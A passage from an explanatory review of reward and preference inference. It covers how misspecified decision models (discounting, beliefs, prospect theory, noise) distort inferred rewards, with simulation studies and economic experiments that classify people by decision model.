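None of these three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because of the potential, which works like a refundable deposit. Suppose two tenants both multiply next month's rewards by 0.9. They have the same reward, except that one also pays a deposit of 900 on moving into flat Y and gets 1,000 back if they leave a month later. At this discount factor the deposit cancels out, so the two tenants behave identically.

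Now suppose a researcher assumes a factor of 0.89. Both tenants behave the same way, so the researcher has no basis for inferring different rewards. But at 0.89 the refund is worth only 890 today, so the deposit costs 10 and the two rewards no longer rank all plans the same way, so the inferred reward cannot be right for both tenants. The theorem covers any model in which potentials do not affect behaviour, provided the person's actions affect what happens next.

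Wrong beliefs about how the world responds cause the same problem. Suppose both tenants believe that half of all applications succeed, and one of them also gains 10 from a success and loses 10 from a failure. These amounts cancel out on average, so the tenants again behave identically. If the researcher assumes that they expect 60% of applications to succeed, the extra amounts add 2 to the value of each application. This theorem covers any model in which only the average reward of an action matters.

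Both mistakes are easy to make. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely check which rate a person used. With Boltzmann choice, a wrong rate still gives a perfect fit in a single environment, so researchers cannot detect the error from that environment's data.

### How far a small mistake can move the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing the harmless differences. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all plans alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that someone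 who pursues one reward instead of the other loses only a small share of what is at stake.

No distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount rate or the assumed beliefs. In the deposit example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor costs the tenant 1% of the refund. That is 10 on a refund of 1,000, but 10,000 on a refund of a million, which could outweigh everything else the tenant cares about.

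Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Under Boltzmann choice with c = 1, someone who values A 0.01 above B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite reward picks A 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, although their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model that responds smoothly to the reward has this problem. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist of a huge potential and a tiny preference.

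These worst-case results can exaggerate the danger. The distance measures losses relative to the person's own range, so it is large for the nearly indifferent person even though getting the wrong option loses them only 0.01. Refunds of a million are also implausible. If a researcher could justify limiting them to 100, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would distort the value of each move by at most 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then satisfy the restriction.

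Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also prove that a nearly correct model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but they show that under further assumptions about how people behave, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a single best-fitting reward, which sequential choices rarely provide, and a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical cases.

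One-off choices between money lotteries are a more favourable case because they involve no deposits. If the person who switched from a sure $40 to a 60% chance of $100 actually believed the chance was 61%, the correct utility of $40 is 61 rather than 60. Here, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the utility.

Larger errors still matter, as they did for the household that doubled its risk of a claim. Leaving probability weighting off a list has much the same effect as getting beliefs wrong. Skalse and Abate leave the analysis of prospect theory to future work.

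### Hyperbolic discounting: when even the correct model is not enough

The models above discount exponentially, so each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way can change their mind about which reward they prefer as time passes.

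*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with the example of a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it looks better than going home. At the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

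The same reward can therefore lead to three kinds of behaviour. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never joins. If the list contained only one of these planners, an observer could infer the wrong reward from the behaviour of the other two.

Even if the researcher knows exactly which planner a person follows, the person's behaviour can leave open what would be best for them. Suppose one person has the gym reward above, and for another, joining is worth 15 more, while exercising and going home from the gym are each worth 30 less. Both halve the rewards of the next step, so the changes cancel out and they behave identically.

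An adviser who thinks that people discount the future too steeply might use an exponential discount factor of 0.9 instead. With the original reward, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the adviser recommends it. With the altered reward, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so the adviser recommends staying at home. Observing more behaviour would never show which recommendation is right.

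Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for all three planners with Boltzmann noise, in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless the adviser's discounting and the person's give the next step the same weight. Even then, it happens in some environments if the two differ at later steps.

The adviser could avoid the problem by keeping the person's own discounting, but would still have to decide whether to follow the plan the person made at home or the wish the person had at the gym.

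Other correct models can also leave much of the reward undetermined. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still learning and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state.

### What another model adds to the list

A longer list is less likely to omit the true model, but it can leave more rewards to choose from. Each added model contributes the rewards that fit the behaviour under that model and rules out none of the others.

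Suppose a lunch app always lists soup first and salad second, and a customer orders soup 60% of the time. A researcher's list contains two models: Boltzmann choice with values in dollars and c = 1, and an equal-errors model in which people pick the worse option 10% of the time. The equal-errors model predicts 90% or 10% soup, so it cannot fit. Boltzmann choice fits only if soup is worth ln(0.6/0.4) = $0.41 more than salad, so the list gives a unique answer.

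The researcher adds a model of inattention, in which the customer takes whatever is listed first half of the time and otherwise follows Boltzmann choice. Soup is listed first, so half of all orders are soup by default. Soup's remaining 10% of orders must come from the half in which the customer pays attention, so an attentive customer picks soup only 20% of the time. Salad is therefore worth ln(0.8/0.2) = $1.39 more than soup. The list now yields two answers, which disagree about which dish the customer prefers.

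Whether the long list is better depends on how likely inattention is. With the short list, the researcher serves soup, which costs an inattentive customer $1.39. With the long list, a cautious researcher serves salad, which costs an attentive customer $0.41. If the chance of inattention is w, the long list does better on average when 1.39w > 0.41(1 − w), or when w is above about 23%.

A free parameter can widen the range much further. Suppose the researcher doesn't know how often the customer takes the first option without looking. If the customer never does this, the researcher infers that soup is better by $0.41. If the customer does it 20% of the time, the two dishes are tied, and as the share approaches 60%, the inferred advantage of salad grows without limit.

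Adding a model does not increase ambiguity if the data rule it out or if it leads to the same reward. Better data can also remove the ambiguity. If the app listed salad first, Boltzmann choice would still predict 60% soup, but the model with 50% inattention would predict only 10%.

### Acting on several rewards

If better data aren't available, the researcher can keep every reward that fits and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most existing methods pick one fitting reward arbitrarily and treat it as the truth, without estimating the possible loss.

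In their example, Alice places unknown values on three kinds of object along a road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. Her true preference is 0.39. The researchers gave their algorithm six pieces of evidence, including a demonstration and several comparisons. The rewards that fitted this evidence put her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence doesn't show which direction she prefers. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, half the worst-case error of 1.64 for an arbitrary fitting reward.

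Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If it is too high for the task, the researcher has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. The cautious estimate does not have to fit the evidence. For the lunch customer, for example, the midpoint between the two answers puts the value of salad $0.49 higher, which neither model supports.

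Caution has two weaknesses when the rewards come from different decision models. First, the losses must be in a common unit, which the lunch example provides by measuring value in dollars. Second, the method protects only against rewards in the set. If the true model is not on the list, the true reward may be outside the set, and the loss may exceed the calculated worst case.

Averaging over models weights each one by its probability. If the researcher puts the probability of inattention at 20%, soup is the better choice on average, and at 25% it is salad. The researcher cannot tell which probability is right from the customer's orders, because both models predict exactly 60% soup. Data on other customers who saw the dishes in both sequences could help, provided that this customer resembles them. Averaging also gives no weight to models missing from the list.

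### Declining to answer

A researcher can also check whether the best model fits well enough in absolute terms, and decline to infer a reward if it doesn't. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compares people with simulated choosers who pick at random. For each model, it sets a cut-off for fit that only about 2.5% of the random choosers beat, and discards people who don't beat it. For two classes of model, even a perfect fit failed this test, because random choosers could also fit perfectly.

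The test identifies people whose apparent preferences could be an accident. It doesn't detect a systematic mistake, such as fitting expected utility to Paul, because his one-prize choices are perfectly orderly. It also doesn't help much with a model as flexible as Boltzmann choice, unless the same values have to explain choices in more than one setting, such as both versions of the lunch menu.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a system to infer rewards from behaviour. This could capture mistakes that nobody has thought to put on a list. But someone has to supply the known rewards, and people may make different mistakes in a game with a known score than when they buy insurance.

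## Simulations: how well rewards and models are recovered when the truth is known

Simulations can measure how often a researcher with ordinary data would choose the wrong reward, which a theorem showing that two rewards fit the same behaviour does not tell us. The researcher specifies a reward and a planner, uses them to generate choices by computer, and checks whether an inference method given only those choices recovers the reward.

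Nobody can run the same check on people, because there is no independent record of what they want. *Human irrationality* considers asking volunteers for both their behaviour and their reward, but points out that the researcher would then have to know which biases had affected the volunteers' reports. Simulated people are only as realistic as the formula that generates their choices, so a method that works on them may still fail on real people. Failures in simulation are more informative, because a method that can't recover the reward of a simulated person who fits its assumptions exactly is unlikely to do better with someone who doesn't.

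### Learning the planner instead of listing candidates

A researcher who distrusts every candidate list could try to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid had a positive or negative reward, and the demonstrators sometimes slipped sideways when they moved.

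There were twelve kinds of demonstrator, consisting of six planners without noise and the same six with Boltzmann noise. One of the six planned perfectly. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naïve and one sophisticated. The other three were a short-sighted planner that looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one that underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Shah and colleagues based the short-sighted and hyperbolic planners on 2016 work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who had inferred preferences by building particular biases into the model by hand.

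For each kind of demonstrator, a neural network received 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the demonstrator would do on every square of a grid. The researchers used the network in place of the planner and adjusted its parameters, the rewards it took as input, or both, until its actions matched the demonstrator's. They then planned the best route for the inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward it would collect.

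| Method | Average reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learn both, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner first, from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning from scratch failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid, but a reversed planner also meets that condition. The last two methods in the table add a normative assumption. One starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, which in effect assumes that people are roughly rational. The other needs someone to supply the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids.

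The learner that started from scratch nevertheless predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, kept the rewards the same and compared each method's predicted actions with the demonstrator's. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, this learner predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 60–64% for the other methods in the table. It also predicted best for the other eleven demonstrators, so a researcher who chose methods by their predictions would have ended up with a nearly worthless reward every time.

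Oddly, the paper gives the same score of 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, although they behaved quite differently. Either the inferred rewards hardly responded to the behaviour or the table contains a mistake. The failure doesn't depend on that figure, since a variant that adjusted the planner and the reward in turn scored −3.9% on average, with scores for individual demonstrators between −8.7% and −0.8%.

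Shah and colleagues also replaced the network with an exact algorithm for perfect planning. It scored 98.1% on the perfect planner, about ten points more than the methods that learned the planner successfully. On the perfect planner with Boltzmann noise it scored only 8.7%, because a model without mistakes has to treat every slip as deliberate. Its predictions were poor even where its reward was excellent. It matched 26% of the perfect planner's actions, when guessing among the five available moves would match 20%. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes exact matches hard.)

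Bias lowered scores much less than noise did. The exact algorithm scored between 87% and 99% on the five biased demonstrators without noise. But the scoring was lenient. A demonstrator who ends up on the best square shows where it is, and an assistant can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. The score hardly depends on how the other squares rank, so it provides little evidence about tasks where that ranking matters.

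### What a two-model list would have achieved

Shah and colleagues did not test a candidate list, but their results allow a rough estimate of how well one would have done. Suppose the list contained perfect planning and Boltzmann choice, and the researcher selected whichever better predicted a demonstrator's actions in the grids with moved walls. Going by the average scores, the researcher would have selected perfect planning for the six demonstrators without noise and Boltzmann choice for the six with noise. In all twelve cases, the selected model also gave the better reward. The average reward obtained would have been 85.7%, compared with 79.7% for Boltzmann choice alone and 86.4% for the network that started from a near-perfect planner.

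The list would have done this well even though neither of its two rigid models was exactly right for ten of the twelve demonstrators. But if the researcher had added the from-scratch learner, which is very flexible, the same rule of choosing by predictive accuracy would have selected it every time, and the average would have fallen to 2.6%.

The calculation probably slightly overstates how well the list performs. For the short-sighted demonstrators, the two models' published accuracies, averaged over ten runs, differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so the rule might well choose the wrong model in a single run.

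Learning the planner helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. With some rewards known, the network that learned the planner scored almost 99% on them, while the network that assumed Boltzmann choice scored 77% on the naïve ones and 75% on the sophisticated ones. But overall, Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases, and a candidate list is one way to find it.

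### When the researcher knows the kind of bias

*Human irrationality* avoided the network's errors by calculating the exact probability of every possible reward. Its main test used 20 small random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The simulated people had biases of adjustable strength, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control.

Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

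In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting of the future and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps, was better than leaving short-sightedness out. This is encouraging for short lists of candidate models, because the robustness theorems allow for much worse outcomes when a model is only nearly correct.

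A correctly modelled bias can make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward they had, so the observer remained almost as uncertain as before and gave the true reward a probability of about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. After watching this driver, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

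Of the biases tested in the random environments, only the one based on prospect theory never made behaviour more informative. That bias shrank large rewards and magnified losses but did not distort probabilities, so the result doesn't cover the full theory.

### Expected utility and prospect theory in robot navigation

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the models on the usual candidate list. In its simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and can go forward, slow down, stop or turn. Each action can have many outcomes because the pedestrians' movements vary, so choosing an action is like choosing a lottery. The researchers ran each action 50 times to estimate its possible outcomes.

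The reward is a weighted sum of five features: the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far it makes them swerve, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. Simulated users chose one action from each pair, with Boltzmann noise. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with either Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters or stronger distortions, including a λ of 3. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the five weights. The other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the weights.

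Each learner did best with users who fit its decision model. With prospect-theory users, the expected-utility learner continued to make worse choices as the number of comparisons grew, while the prospect-theory learner steadily improved. With expected-utility users, the prospect-theory learner did worse because it had more parameters to estimate from the same data.

More data can't correct the expected-utility learner's error, because the error changes with the probabilities. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of a collision, its worst outcome. Under the simulation's weighting formula, with the 1992 parameter for losses, the user gives that outcome a weight of almost 8%. The learner can match this caution only by treating collisions as about four times as bad as the user thinks they are. But if the chance of a collision is 40%, as it might be in a crowded doorway, the user gives it a nearly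 accurate weight of 39%. The learner would then overstate the user's caution by about a factor of four.

Tung and colleagues conclude that the prospect-theory learner can separate the weights from the user's attitude to risk, but their evidence is indirect. They measured how much lower the value of the learner's chosen action was than that of the action the user would choose, and did not report how close the five estimated weights came to the true ones. A learner with the wrong weights can still choose the right actions if errors in its other parameters compensate, just as Nora's utility predicts all of Paul's choices between one-prize lotteries. The results are also preliminary, with five runs per condition and no human users.

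In the study, the computer did not choose between the models. Each learner's model was fixed from the start, and only the researchers knew which kind of user it faced. A researcher with a candidate list has to infer the kind of user from the same comparisons. They could avoid the choice by always using prospect theory, since it includes expected utility as a special case. The extra parameters would slow learning for expected-utility users, but that slowdown should shrink as data accumulate, whereas the error from wrongly assuming expected utility does not go away.

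### Sorting one person at a time

Economists often choose a decision model for each person separately. They give someone a set of lottery pairs, fit expected utility and rank-dependent utility to the answers, and use a statistical test to decide whether the person distorts probabilities. Monroe (2020), in *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, simulated this procedure for two existing sets of lotteries. One is a set of 100 pairs that John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, and the other comes from a 2016 study of insurance by Glenn Harrison and Jia Min Ng.

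Part of the problem is false alarms, where the test classifies an expected-utility maximiser as someone who distorts probabilities. The simulated expected-utility maximisers had risk-aversion coefficients from 0 to 1 and various amounts of noise. At the usual 5% significance level, the test should produce a false alarm for 5% of them. The actual rate was generally higher with both sets of lotteries, and often above 10%. It rose with noise, since random mistakes can look like distorted probabilities.

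The other half is misses, where the test classifies someone who distorts probabilities as an expected-utility maximiser. For these simulations, Monroe kept the risk-aversion coefficient at 0.5 and the noise at a fixed level, and varied the two parameters of the weighting function from 0.5 to 2.5. When both are 1, there is no distortion. At one point in this range, with parameters of 1.58 and 1.36, a person gives a 10% chance a weight of less than 1%, so they all but ignore it. The test often missed even this person:

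| Chance of missing the distortion | Hey and Orme's lotteries | Harrison and Ng's lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Wald test | 93% | 90% |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 30% | 53% |

The Wald test measures how far the estimated weighting parameters are from 1, relative to their uncertainty, while the likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the larger model fits. Economists usually aim for a miss rate of at most 20%, which neither test achieved here. With the Wald test, this person was no more likely to be classified as distorting probabilities than many people who didn't distort them. The likelihood-ratio test did far better with the same lotteries, so part of the problem is the choice of test. Even so, Monroe concludes that people would have to make many more choices or researchers would have to redesign the lotteries substantially.

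These rates apply to only one pair of parameters. An earlier thesis, *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics* (Monroe, 2018), simulated 500,000 people choosing between Harrison and Ng's lotteries, half following expected utility and half following rank-dependent utility. For most parameter values, the procedure correctly classified the people who followed rank-dependent utility less than half the time, and more often classified them as expected-utility maximisers. The thesis also found that misclassification can cause large welfare losses.

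Monroe (2019), in *Statistical Power and the Individual Level Estimation of Risk Preferences*, points out that the reliability of a classification also depends on the mix of people. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% and the miss rate is 30%, as they were for the likelihood-ratio test with Hey and Orme's lotteries. If half of a group distorts probabilities, about 75% of the people classified as expected-utility maximisers really are. If 80% of the group distorts them, only about 43% are, and the researcher would conclude that only 58% of the group distorts probabilities.

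A miss doesn't always matter much. Misses are most common when the weighting parameters are close to 1, where the two models give nearly the same choices and reward. A miss does more damage for someone like the person in the table, whose distortion is large, because the estimated utility function would have to account for that distortion.

### Mistaking noise for a taste for risk

Part of the difficulty arises within a single model. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) studies expected utility with Boltzmann choice and a utility of x^α. A person with α below 1 avoids risk, and one with α above 1 seeks it. The model has only two unknowns, α and the consistency parameter c. Both are identifiable in theory, but estimates from a realistic number of choices can be far off.

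They give an example with two pairs of lotteries:

| Pair | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% chance of 18, otherwise 41 | 2% chance of 8, otherwise 56 |
| 2 | 76% chance of 27, otherwise 47 | 12% chance of 29, otherwise 45 |

A cautious person with α = 0.8 and c = 0.12 picks the second option 74% of the time in pair 1 and 63% of the time in pair 2. A risk-seeker with α = 1.2 and c = 0.0188 has the same rates after rounding. But an adviser choosing for them between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing would need to pick the sure 50 for the cautious person and the gamble for the risk-seeker.

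The two people look alike because the second option in each pair is much better on average, so almost anyone would prefer it. The choices therefore show how noisy a person is but hardly anything about their attitude to risk. The exponent α also changes the scale of utility. The utility of 100 is 40 when α is 0.8 and 251 when it is 1.2, so c must be smaller when α is larger to produce the same amount of noise. In the simulations, the estimates of α and c had a correlation of about −0.7, so a researcher who overestimated one usually underestimated the other.

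Olschewski and colleagues simulated 60 choices per person, 10,000 times for each set-up, with noise similar to that of real people. They compared three ways of selecting the lottery pairs. The first drew pairs at random. The second used a set from earlier studies, which left out pairs in which one option was plainly better and pairs with very unequal average payoffs. The third kept only pairs where the preferred option changes at some value of α between 0.2 and 2.8.

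| Lottery pairs | Average error in α | Estimates of α off by more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 72% |
| Without plainly better options | 21% | 42% |
| Preferred option changes with α | 12% | 17% |

An error of 0.2 in the wrong direction is enough to make a cautious person look risk-neutral or risk-seeking. With random pairs, this kind of mix-up happened about 35% of the time.

The consistency parameter, c, was even harder to estimate. With random pairs, the average estimate was about five times the true value. Rescaling the utilities to cover a similar range for every α removed most of the correlation and made the estimates of c much more accurate, but it did not improve the estimates of α and sometimes made them worse. A researcher who cares mainly about the reward therefore gains more from choosing better lotteries than from rescaling.

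Asking 60 different questions gave estimates at least as good as asking 15 questions four times each, even for c. But the simulation assumed that the researcher knew the noise formula. Even without a formula, a researcher can repeat a question to see how often a person changes their answer, so repeated questions are still useful for checking whether the formula is right.

### How many choices each person has to make

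Olschewski and colleagues also worked out how many choices it would take to reach a given accuracy for one person:

| Goal | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| Average error of about 5% in α | 180 |
| Average error of about 10% in c | 300 |
| Average error of about 5% in c | about 900 |

The figure for α applies only to the pairs where the preferred option changes with α. With either of the other two sets, no realistic number of choices would be enough. The figures for c hold only if utilities are rescaled. Published studies have estimated people's utility functions from as few as 10 to 20 choices, and rarely from more than 100. Prospect theory has more parameters to estimate, and Olschewski and colleagues expect it to need even more data.

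A shortage of data can also make a correct model look wrong. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people who each made 100 choices in Hey and Orme's design. Wilcox then estimated their utilities and noise with the true model and used the estimates to predict 50 choices between lotteries with a different set of prizes. Each person's true choice probabilities would have explained 60–70% of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer lottery, but the estimates typically explained barely 10%.

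Counting how often each person had chosen the safer lottery in the first 100 choices gave better predictions than the true model with estimated parameters. The problem was worse for rank-dependent utility, which has more parameters. So if a decision model predicts a person's new choices badly, that is weak evidence against the model, and an experimenter might wrongly reject it or wrongly conclude that people's preferences are unstable.

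With a list of candidate models, the researcher needs enough data both to estimate each model and to tell the models apart. Telling them apart can require many extra observations, as the example of Nora and Paul shows. Suppose that when one option is worth $10 more to them than the other, each of them picks it 73% of the time. If a researcher offers $72 for the lottery that pays $100 or $50 with equal chance, Nora will keep the lottery about 55% of the time and Paul about 45%. The researcher would have to repeat the offer about 280 times to each person to sort 95% of such people correctly, even if everything else about them were already known.

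Making all the amounts ten times as large would reduce the number of offers needed from about 280 to three if the noise stayed the same in dollars. If the noise also grew tenfold, the researcher would still need about 280.

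## Experiments and field data: sorting real people by decision model

Researchers can sort people by decision model even when each person has answered too few questions to fit a model to that person alone. They estimate the models from everyone's answers together, usually with a finite mixture model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of a few types whose shares of the population are unknown.

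### How the sorting works

Let πₖ be the share of the group that belongs to type k. Let fₖ be the probability that someone of type k would give exactly the answers that a particular person gave. The researcher doesn't know the person's type, so the probability of those answers is an average over the types:

L = π₁f₁ + … + π_K f_K.

The researcher multiplies these probabilities over everyone in the group, then looks for the shares and model parameters that make the product as large as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person belongs to type k:

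τₖ = πₖfₖ / L.

Suppose an expected-utility type picks the safer of two lotteries 50% of the time and a prospect-theory type picks it 70% of the time. (Real models predict a different rate for each pair, but the arithmetic is the same.) Someone answers ten questions and picks the safer lottery eight times. The probability of those answers is 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 for the first type and 0.7⁸ × 0.3² = 0.0052 for the second. If the types are equally common, the probability that the person follows prospect theory is 0.0052/(0.0052 + 0.00098) = 84%. If 80% of the group follows prospect theory instead, the probability rises to 96%.

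| Safer choices out of 10 | Probability of prospect theory, types equally common | Probability of prospect theory, 80% of the group follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 42% |
| 6 | 49% | 80% |
| 8 | 84% | 96% |

With so few questions, a person's classification depends heavily on how everyone else answered, but with 100 questions it usually doesn't. For example, picking the safer lottery 70 times out of 100 is about 3,700 times as likely under prospect theory as under the other model, so the probability that the person follows prospect theory is above 99.9% in both columns.

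To find the best shares and parameters, researchers usually start from a guess and calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type. They set each type's share to its average probability across people, refit each model with people weighted by their probability of belonging to that type, and repeat. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the procedure can miss the best solution and stop at one that is only better than those near it.

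### Most people distort probabilities

*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) used this method on three experiments with real money, two in Zurich with 179 and 118 participants and one in Beijing with 151. Participants stated cash values for lotteries over gains and losses, giving an average of about 50 answers each in the first Zurich experiment, 40 in the second and 28 in Beijing. In all three experiments, roughly 80% of people weighted probabilities nonlinearly, as prospect theory predicts. The other 20% weighted them almost linearly and behaved much like people who maximise their average winnings. The estimated probability that a person belonged to their assigned type was close to 1.

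Bruhin and colleagues did not fix one of the types as expected utility in advance. Every type used the same weighting function,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

with its own values of γ and δ. When both are 1, the probabilities are undistorted. "Expected utility" is a name for the type whose estimates came out close to that.

The expected-utility label fits some people better than others. The supplement to *Risk and Rationality* (2010) splits the prospect-theory group in two and reports separate results for men and women. The expected-utility type makes up 18% of the men and 24% of the women. Under the estimated parameters, men of this type give a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 6%, while women of this type give it about 10%, the same distortion as the household with the $1,000 deductible. The women's estimates are less precise, but an adviser who trusted the label would overlook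 this distortion.

"Prospect theory" here also leaves out loss aversion. Sproul and Michaud (2017), in *Heterogeneity in loss aversion*, point out that the experiments could not measure it because none of the lotteries combined gains with losses. If all the outcomes are losses, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the values of both the lottery and the sure amount, so it cancels out when the two are compared.

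Sproul and Michaud studied loss aversion using data from 181 Vietnamese villagers, who also chose between lotteries that could bring either a gain or a loss. About 80% of the villagers were mildly loss averse, with an average λ of 1.5, and the other 20% had an average of 9.75. Few villagers were close to the overall average of about 3. However, the method calculates three parameters for each villager from three answers, the points at which the villager switches from one column of lotteries to the other. There are no extra answers to check for mistakes, so carelessness could account for some of the extreme values.

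*Mixture models of choice under risk* (Conte, Hey and Moffatt, 2009) used far more data on each person. 53 students at the University of York each chose one lottery from each of 100 pairs on each of five days, giving 500 choices per student. The candidate list contained expected utility and rank-dependent utility. People with the same decision model could differ in how curved their utility was and, for rank-dependent utility, in how much they distorted probabilities.

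The estimated share of rank-dependent types was 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 91%. The model assigned all but one student to a type with near certainty. Some students classed as rank-dependent weighted probabilities almost linearly, so Conte and colleagues note that somewhat fewer than 80% really distort them. Other formulas for utility and probability weighting fitted less well and gave noticeably different shares.

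Both studies found that about a fifth of people follow expected utility, but their estimates of those people's preferences differ. In the Zurich and Beijing experiments, this type would value an even chance of £150 or nothing at close to its average payoff of £75, while a typical person of this type in York would value it at about £34.

The York students in the expected-utility group also made larger errors, with estimated noise more than twice that of the rank-dependent group (0.074 against 0.034, on a scale where the best outcome has a utility of 1). Conte and colleagues gave each type a single noise level, so the model could have put someone who distorts probabilities into the expected-utility group because their choices were erratic. Bruhin and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating noise separately for each person.

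### Sorting choices instead of people

Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, also fitted a mixture of two models to laboratory lottery choices and found support for both. Unlike the other studies, they assigned each choice, rather than each person, to a model. Their mixture assumes that each choice comes from expected utility with probability π and from prospect theory otherwise, so the same person can use different models for different questions.

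Suppose one decision model picks the safer lottery 50% of the time, another picks it 70% of the time, and the two have equal shares. The group should pick the safer lottery 60% of the time whether each person keeps one model or the model is drawn afresh for each choice, but people should vary more if each keeps one model. In that case, the chance that someone picks the safer lottery ten times out of ten is the average of 0.5¹⁰ and 0.7¹⁰, or 1.5%. If the model is drawn afresh for each choice, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

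A 50% share for expected utility therefore means that half of the people follow it if researchers sort people, but it could mean that everyone follows it half of the time if they sort choices. Using a candidate list means assuming that each person follows one model, which Harrison and Rutström's result neither supports nor refutes. The distinction matters for the reward because they estimated separate parameters for each theory. Someone who switches between the theories would also switch between two utility functions, and an adviser would have to decide which one to use.

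### Adding a third theory

The labels also depend on which theories are on the list. Salience theory, proposed by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, assumes that people pay most attention to events in which the options' payoffs differ sharply. A lottery's value then depends on the alternatives, whereas expected utility theory and prospect theory value each lottery separately.

Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in a different paper called *Risk and Rationality*, put all three theories on the list. They used pairs of lotteries like this one:

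| Probability | Lottery X | Lottery Y |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 66% | z | z |
| 1% | 0 | 2,400 |

If z is 2,400, Y is a sure amount and most people choose it. If z is 0, most people choose X. The switch violates the independence axiom, so expected utility can't explain it.

Participants faced each pair in two forms. In the linked form, one draw decided both lotteries, as in the table. The two lotteries then always pay z together, so z attracts no attention and salience theory predicts no switch. In the separate form, each lottery had its own draw, so when z is 0, X can pay 2,500 while Y pays nothing. This outcome stands out, so salience theory can explain the switch. Prospect theory predicts the same behaviour in both forms.

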